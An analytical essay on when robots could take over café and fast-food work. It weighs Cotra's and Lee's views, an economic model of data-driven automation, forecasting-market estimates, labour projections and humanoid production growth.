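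Self-sufficient AI would have to do far more than run a café. Cotra defines it as AI systems that control enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers with no human labour. Even if every person died, these systems would have to mine quartz, make it into chips and repair whatever broke. A robot café can buy its milk from people and have human mechanics fix its robots. Robots could therefore run a café well before either forecaster's date for self-sufficient AI.

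Part of Cotra's probability also comes from the possibility that AI much more intelligent than people would skip ordinary robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Neither forecast is about price. A café could keep employing a barista for years after robots could do the job, if the barista cost less.

The arguments behind the dates carry over to kitchens better than the dates do.

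### Why robots might improve on many tasks at once

Cotra's main argument is that developers automated the early, easy mental tasks one at a time, with separate programs for arithmetic and chess, for example. Harder tasks such as coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions then became possible to automate at about the same time, because developers trained models on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same course, from factory robots that do one thing, through self-driving cars that handle many scenes but only drive, to general-purpose robots.

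If she is right, the café's many occasional tasks are less of an obstacle than they look, because developers would not need separate projects for bins, napkins and broken glass. π0.7 provides a little evidence for this. It could use a French press without any robot data on that task, though its success rate of 60 to 80% on new tasks still needs to improve a lot.

Cotra also thinks humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. One can test this for a given task by having a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do the task, the body is adequate and the software is the missing part. By that test she is right about a good deal of café work, since people have remotely controlled simple two-fingered grippers to do many kitchen tasks while making training data. This test shows little about how fast the robot could work and nothing about how long its body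 would last.

Language models already supply part of the missing software. In π0.7, a language component chooses the next small job, and there is no obvious reason a better one couldn't also decide whether to serve waiting customers or empty a full bin first. This is the same kind of planning that office work requires, so progress in language models should carry over almost directly.

AI may also speed up the research. The Rundown AI reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Robotics would gain less from the same help, because someone has to run the robot and put the dishes back after each trial. Suppose a robotics project spends half its time on software and analysis and half on physical testing. If AI made the software and analysis five times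 as fast, the whole project would go about 1.7 times as fast, and even if that work took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. More robots or good simulations could shorten the testing, but both cost money.

### Bodies that have to be built and repaired

Lee begins with Starship's delivery robots, which he saw at George Mason University six years before the interview. They were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make them more reliable, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

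He worries more about repair than about manufacturing. A robot isn't worth buying, however skilled it is, if it has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out. In the hypothetical café, if a technician's visit cost $200, weekly breakdowns would cost about $870 a month. That is more than 40% of the $2,000 available for replacing the last worker.

Robots also can't multiply as software does, because somebody has to build each one. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase that required only more computing power. Cotra mentions that factories now make about 10,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year, they would take nine years to make one for each of the 4.5 million American counter workers and fast-food cooks, assuming nobody else bought any. Reaching 100 million would take 14 years, which is within the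 10 to 20 years that Lee allows between a good prototype and robots on that scale. Cotra replies that once such a trend starts, forecasters should extend it, as they should have done for solar panels.

Low pay also makes food-service robots harder to justify financially. Epoch AI cites 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States with a median salary of $133,000. A counter worker on $15 an hour earns about $31,000 for a full-time year, less than a quarter as much, so replacing one saves far less in wages to cover the cost of the robot.

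A robot's mistakes can also cause physical harm, which is usually harder to undo than an office mistake. Office mistakes are not always reversible, and Epoch's researcher was alarmed to see an agent's cursor hover over the button that would have sent a garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. But he could stop it, and most office software keeps a draft. When a robot tips hot coffee over a customer, nobody can undo it. Companies can therefore release a half-reliable language model and let users catch its errors, which gives them users, income and data early, but they have to keep a half-reliable robot behind a barrier or in the laboratory.

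Lee therefore expects simpler machines than humanoids to do most of the work. A robot fixed to the floor can often do 90% of a task at lower cost than a humanoid, if a person brings it the parts. He thinks firms will automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand the operation. Sweetgreen's salad machine, which relies on people to chop the vegetables and fill the dispensers, is an early example, though it automates far less than 95% of the job.

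He also says he would change his mind if factories began making large numbers of cheap, durable humanoids. He would then expect robots to take over much more work even if their hands stayed clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. A café owner could similarly fit bigger lids, taps and fridge handles.

### Work that produces its own training data

Both sides of this debate depend on data, since broad training needs recordings of a broad range of work. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia model where those recordings come from. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, the data makes machines better at the task, and better machines do more of it. Human work produces this data too, so workers train the machines that replace them.

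A firm in the model gives a task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. If a person costs *w* an hour and completes *p* units of the task, and a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m*, the firm automates when

r/m < w/p

Suppose a worker paid $20 an hour wipes 20 tables an hour, which comes to $1 a table. A robot that costs $10 an hour and wipes five tables an hour costs $2 a table, so the worker keeps the job even though the robot can do it. When more data raises the robot's rate to 15 tables an hour, its cost falls to 67 cents a table and the firm switches to the robot. Tasks with little data have a low *m*, so firms automate them last.

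Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on two quantities. One, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The other, η, measures how strongly additional data raises a machine's productivity. If data about one task is no help with any other, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run when

σ ≤ 1/η

and may stay partly automated for ever when σ is larger. When tasks substitute for each other easily, firms put their machines where data is already plentiful, which produces still more data there, and the data-poor tasks fall further behind. When tasks complement each other, firms need more of the neglected tasks as everything else grows, so data about them accumulates as well.

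Café tasks are strong complements, because making more lattes doesn't make up for a lack of clean cups. σ is therefore low, and the model points to eventual full automation. But if customers are as happy with a coffee machine in a lobby as with a café, firms may install more machines and never automate table clearing.

Full automation may be a long way off. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, if the stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a *power law*, in proportion to a negative power of time. The table uses invented numbers to compare one such path with a share that halves every five years.

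| Year | Tasks left to people, power law | Tasks left to people, halving every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 0.16% |

The two paths are identical for the first ten years shown, so a forecaster can't tell from early progress which one applies. On the power-law path, each halving takes twice as long as the one before. People remain in those tasks because they are still cheaper, even where a machine could do the work.

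This slow finish depends on a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let firms invest in more machines, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, even if additional data helps less and less, but wages still stagnate. The model therefore supports a slow last stretch only while machines stay scarce, and how long that lasts depends on how fast factories can build them.

### Which café tasks leave a record

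The model also covers data that helps with more than one task. If chains of these *spillovers* connect every task to every other, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the values of σ and η. But progress can be very uneven until then. Automation may advance quickly in a "core" of closely connected tasks, where data from one task helps with the others, and slowly in a "periphery" that gets little useful data from the core. Strong links within the core delay the periphery further, because they give firms more reason to keep investing in the core.

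Office work looks like a core and kitchen work like part of the periphery. A robot can learn from text about cafés that milk goes in the fridge, and planning skills can transfer the same way, but it can't learn from text how hard to grip a wet glass. Video of people at work transfers better, though still imperfectly, as Dyna's slow gains from a million hours of it showed.

The model's assumption that work leaves data behind is roughly true in an office, where programmers save their code and customer-service agents type their replies. It is mostly false in a café, where a barista wiping a table leaves no record unless a camera is running.

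Yet the supply of work to record is enormous. If we guess that the 3.85 million fast food and counter workers in the United States average 30 hours a week, filming 1% of them for one week would produce more than a million hours of video, as much as Dyna used in total. Employers would have to persuade them to wear cameras, and some workers would understandably object to training their replacements.

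Even complete recordings would be lopsided, with many lattes and very few blocked drains. Cotra would answer that future models won't need many examples, because they will read the manual, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. That seems plausible for a drain, but less attractive for hot oil or allergens, where a bad first attempt may hurt somebody.

Firms also have little reason to collect the rare examples early. Farboodi and colleagues find that when tasks complement each other, firms put too few machines into data-poor tasks because they ignore the data's value to everyone else. A café chain that used a clumsy robot to unblock its drains this year would bear the full cost of the robot's mistakes, while other chains would also benefit from what it learned.

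## When these jobs might be automated

Published forecasts of when restaurant work, or work in general, will be automated range from 2029 to the next century. Much of that range exists because forecasters are predicting different events. A robot might be able to cook years before any restaurant runs without staff. One such restaurant would hardly change the number of Americans working at fast-food counters and grills, which is now about 4.5 million.

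### A robot that can cook

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts into one estimate. In *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, Barnett asks forecasters there whether a robot will be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen before 2030. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* is a play-money betting market on the same question, and it lists the conditions. The robot must prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens that weren't in its training. Each dish must need three or more ingredients and some real preparation. No more than 1% of the dishes may fail, and the robot may take at most 130% of a professional cook's average time. It can have up to a week to learn where things are.

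In October 2024, 296 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 27%. Manifold's traders put it at 24% in September 2025. Both forecasts predate π0.7, the robot model that could make espresso and slice zucchini by April 2026, so forecasters might give a higher chance now. Robots still need to improve a lot, though. π0.7 failed at 20 to 40% of tasks that were new to it, and the meat-cooking robot Zippy works at 60% of human speed.

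The failure limit is also hard to check. A robot that spoils one dish in twenty would make twenty good dishes in a row 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 dishes without a failure, so a short public demonstration couldn't show that a robot meets the limit.

Forecasters considered cooking much harder for AI than some demanding office work. On the same day, they gave an 88% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, and an 83% chance that it would translate mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check.

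Forecasters are more hopeful about robots making coffee. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. In May 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance that a robot would pass it before 2029 at 73%. The robot has 20 minutes, and someone must document the result publicly.

The coffee test has a much higher probability than the cook question, even though its deadline is earlier, mainly because one success is enough. A robot that makes the coffee successfully half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, but an owner couldn't leave it in charge of a café. Neither test requires the robot to mop the floor or put away a delivery, and neither limits its price.

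### The first automated McDonald's

Metaculus' *When will the first fully automated McDonalds open in the United States?* (2022) opened that December, when news outlets were reporting on the automated restaurant near Fort Worth. In October 2025, 96 forecasters estimated that the opening would happen on 19 June 2029. If that date is their median, as is usual on Metaculus, they gave about even odds of such a restaurant opening by then.

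Forecasters give even odds to a fully automated McDonald's by mid-2029, but only about a one in four chance to a robot cook before 2030. The restaurant may be easier because McDonald's could build it around its machines, offer a short menu and leave out the seats, while the robot would have to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some forecasters may also have counted a restaurant as "fully automated" even if a cleaner came at night.

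A large chain could also run a first site at a loss, for publicity or to learn from it. A first site may also soon close, as Kernel's robot restaurant in Manhattan did within a year. The opening date of the hundredth such restaurant would be a better guide to timing, because few chains would build a hundred that lose money.

### Employment in 2035

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of how employment in various American occupations will change from its 2025 level. The table shows the figures for 5 December 2026. The last column gives the middle half of the combined forecast, with a quarter of the probability below it and a quarter above.

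| Group | Median change by 2030 | Median change by 2035 | Middle half for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant servers | +1.0% | −1.8% | −14.4% to +11.6% |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.1% | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% |
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All jobs | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

The forecasters expect a far larger share of jobs to be lost in software development than in serving or cleaning. They are unsure whether the number of servers will rise or fall by 2035, and their range is 26 points wide, with large changes in both directions. When Metaculus launched the hub, the forecasters expected the number of servers to grow by 2035, so they have become slightly more pessimistic.

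In Metaculus' *Restaurant Servers*, professional forecaster Patric Molgaard notes that food-service employment has grown even though self-service restaurants have long existed, and he expects this to continue. Ľuboš Saloky, another professional forecaster, thinks the work is hard to automate because it requires someone to be present in a crowded, unpredictable room. He sees more danger in customers moving to restaurants that have no servers.

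Molgaard's argument is sound for kiosks and salad machines, which leave many tasks to people. It is weaker for a robot that could do those tasks, because no restaurant has had one. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as restaurant servers* lists other considerations. One is that staff turnover is high, so owners could cut jobs without firing anyone. Another is that people who lose office jobs to AI may move into manual work. If many of them applied for café jobs, wages could fall, and robots would save less money.

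Both forecasters seem to have waiters in mind, who are only a rough stand-in for counter workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes separate projections for waiters and counter workers. According to its *Employment Projections* (2026), total US employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* shows how food-service and related occupations compare with that average.

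| Projected change, 2025–35 | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Much faster growth than average | Restaurant cooks |
| Faster growth than average | Fast food and counter workers |
| Slower growth than average | Fast-food cooks, waiters and waitresses |
| Decline | Dishwashers, short-order cooks, food preparation workers, cashiers |

The previous round of projections showed counter workers gaining about 200,000 jobs by 2034, according to the Roosevelt Institute, or about 5% of the 3.8 million jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2024. Retail employment, by contrast, is projected to fall by 0.2% by 2035.

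These projections are poor evidence that food-service jobs won't be automated, because the bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment in 2035, so the method can't project mass unemployment, whatever happens to particular jobs.

Metaculus uses the bureau's projections as a baseline with little AI. It also asks its forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level. In that case, they predict 0.7% more jobs in 2035 instead of 2.2% fewer, so further progress in AI seems to lower their forecast by about three percentage points. This estimate is rough because some forecasters answered only one of the two questions.

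### Forecasts about AI in general

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030, which cover robots as well as software. The full paper (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) sets out what robots can do in each.

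| Scenario for 2030 | What robots can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Wash dishes as quickly as people | 47% |
| Rapid | Nearly all household and industrial tasks, faster than people | 14% |

The 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress is not the probability of a good dishwashing robot by 2030, because each scenario also describes research, coding and creative work, and people chose whichever fitted best overall. Someone who expected brilliant software and clumsy robots could reasonably have picked "moderate". As a forecast for kitchens alone, 61% would sound very optimistic, since an ability counts only if the machine is as cheap and reliable as a person, a much stricter condition than working in a demonstration.

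The AI experts gave almost the same combined probability (62%), and the skilled forecasters gave 55%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mostly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expect AI to remove only about 10 million American jobs by 2050, fewer than the 11.5 million now held by counter workers, fast-food cooks, cashiers and retail salespeople. If cheap and reliable robots could do nearly all physical tasks by 2030, it would be surprising for so many employers to still be paying people to do these jobs 20 years later. The economists may be putting too much weight on the slow spread of earlier technologies, or they may expect the people who lose those jobs to find others.

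The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gives much earlier dates, but for research and white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither milestone includes physical work, and the group's earlier *AI Futures Model* (2025) also defined superintelligence by cognitive tasks.

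If the group is right, faster robotics research would still affect cafés, though physical testing would limit the speedup. A forecast that office work could be automated by 2028 therefore doesn't apply to baristas.

### How earlier forecasts have done

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, contains the best-known estimate for fast-food jobs. It gives a probability of 0.92 that computer-controlled machines could take over the work of fast-food preparation and serving staff, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, using O*NET's ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs.

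Thirteen years later, no machine can do the whole job, and American fast-food restaurants employ slightly more people than before the pandemic. That doesn't yet refute the estimate, because two decades would end in 2033, and Frey and Osborne were estimating what would be technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs. Still, their method probably made fast-food work look too easy to automate. O*NET rates dexterity by human standards, and counter work needs little by those standards, but it includes tasks that are difficult for a robot, such as restocking a fridge.

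AI researchers have predicted some advances too early and others too late. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, they gave even odds that AI could write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027 and work in retail by 2031. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee within about six years. Language models could write the essays several years before 2026. The laundry forecast was too optimistic, since in 2025 one of the best folding robots could fold only napkins, at 60% of human speed.

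Those are only two results, but they are the most relevant to this comparison. The experts' forecast was too late for writing and too early for laundry. If the retail forecast is also too early, robots won't be doing all the work of a shop assistant in 2031.

Small changes in wording also produce very different dates. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. A year earlier, they had been 2060 and 2164. Forecasts that can move by 13 or 48 years in one year are very weak evidence about when any particular job will be automated.

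Official projections can change direction too. The careers site Vault, citing the Department of Labor, reports that employment of fast-food cooks was projected to fall 14% between 2023 and 2033. Two rounds of projections later, the bureau now forecasts slow growth for the same occupation.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November 2026, they estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. In August, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

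### How long it takes to build two million robots

After developers have made a robot that can run a café, factories need time to produce it in large numbers. If they build *S* robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total after *n* years is

S × (2ⁿ − 1)

With 20,000 robots in the first year, the total is 1.26 million after six years and 2.54 million after seven, so reaching two million takes a little under seven years.

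Factories have already passed that starting figure. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and projects more than 50,000 for the year. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian report on Counterpoint's latest count. A further 12,000 by the end of December would bring the year's total to 50,000.

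If output doubles every year from 50,000 robots in 2026, the total passes two million during the sixth year, 2031. Starting with twice as many robots brings later dates forward by only about a year, and starting with two and a half times as many by a little over a year. The disagreement between current counts therefore matters little. TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year, while Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry body's count of more than 40,000 from China alone.

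The growth rate matters much more. Output is now more than doubling, as Counterpoint's projection for 2026 is about three times its 2025 figure. Morgan Stanley recently raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 shipments, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which would mean growth of about 79% a year from 50,000 in 2026. The research firm Omdia thinks yearly shipments could pass one million by the early 2030s (Fortune, 2026).

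Few of these robots do anything like café work. Counterpoint estimates that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research. Another 19% went to service and guidance, which includes shops and unstaffed pharmacies.

To estimate how much food-service work the robots could do by the end of 2035, suppose that one humanoid in 20 works in an American fast-food restaurant or café for 12 hours a day, every day. Suppose also that the 4.5 million counter workers and fast-food cooks average 30 hours a week. These are all guesses. The table also assumes that every robot can do the whole job and that none wears out.

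| Yearly growth in output | Humanoids built, 2026–35 | Number in US food service | Share of the work at a third of human speed | Share of the work at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 million | 0.3 million | 6% | 18% |
| 79% (the rate IDC's forecast implies) | 21 million | 1.1 million | 22% | 65% |
| 100% | 51 million | 2.6 million | 53% | All of it |

Robots working at a third of human speed could do about half the work by 2035 if robot production doubles every year, but only 6% if it grows by 50% a year. Forecasters who agree about everything a robot can do could therefore still expect very different numbers of jobs if they disagree about how fast production will grow.

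If production doubles every year, about half of all the robots ever built come from the most recent year, so it hardly matters that many of the 2026 models are used for stage dancing. But factories would have to build 25.6 million humanoids in 2035, 512 times as many as in 2026. It's difficult to believe they could find the motors, customers and repair technicians for ten years of such growth. However, a café could use fixed arms and dispensers, which these counts leave out, instead of humanoids for part of the work.

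### How quickly an obsolete job disappears

Molgaard compares the possible effects of AI with what happened to photographic process workers, who developed film and printed pictures. Digital cameras made most of this work unnecessary, but he notes that the occupation took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to shrink by half.

The official counts show a long delay before the collapse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* lists 52,290 photographic processing machine operators, and the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* lists 49,550, a fall of only 5% in six years. An edition of the bureau's careers guide archived in 2004, *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, already predicted little or no employment growth as digital photography became commonplace, which was roughly right for machine operators for several years.

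The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* lists 50,570 workers in a broader group that also includes other process workers, so the decline had probably begun. The Bureau counted 8,880 workers in the same group in May 2020. That is a fall of 82% in nine years, equivalent to halving about every three and a half years, though the start of the pandemic may have lowered the 2020 figure.

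If food-service jobs followed Molgaard's pattern, the 4.5 million would fall to 2.25 million in five years, a loss of 450,000 a year. The decline will probably be slower. Photo labs lost their work because customers stopped bringing in film, and nobody had to install a machine in each lab to replace the staff. People will still want coffee, so every café that replaces its workers will need its own equipment and someone to maintain it.

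However, large chains can move quickly once a machine is ready. Ordering kiosks, for example, reached most McDonald's restaurants within about three years. Kiosks are much simpler than robots and can stand in existing dining rooms, so a chain would probably need at least about three years to adopt robots. Independent cafés would take longer.

### What separates early dates from late ones

The date by which half of today's food-service jobs are gone depends on when robots can do the work, how long they remain more expensive than people, and how quickly owners then install them. The two columns below use invented figures, one set that an optimist about robots might defend and one that a sceptic might.

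| Assumption | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can reliably do every task in a café | 2030 | 2040 |
| Years until they cost less than the last worker | 1 | 8 |
| Years from then until half the jobs have gone | 5 | 15 |
| Half the jobs have gone by | 2036 | 2063 |

The dates are 27 years apart. Ten of those years come from disagreement about when robots will be able to do the work. The other 17 come from delays due to price and adoption, which a question about robot cooks doesn't cover. Better robots would shorten those delays too, because a faster and more durable machine costs less per hour of work it replaces.

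The dates in the early column depend on nearly everything going well. Robots would have to go from failing at a fifth or more of new tasks to running a whole café in about four years, and they would have to become affordable almost at once. Adoption would have to be as fast as the decline in photo processing. If the robots worked at a third of human speed, factories would also have to keep doubling their output until about 2035. Metaculus's forecasters clearly think this is unlikely. Their middle range for restaurant servers in 2035 stops at a 14% loss of jobs, far less than the loss needed by then for jobs to halve in 2036.

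The late column isn't an extreme case, since it has robots able to do all café work by 2040, well within the 50 years Lee expects it to take before AI can sustain itself without people. A sceptic could also add years to the second row if robots wear out quickly or if wages fall as former office workers look for other jobs.

Strict full automation would come even later in both columns, but that would make little difference to employment. If one technician looked after 20 cafés that had each employed two people per shift, 39 of the 40 jobs on each shift would already be gone.
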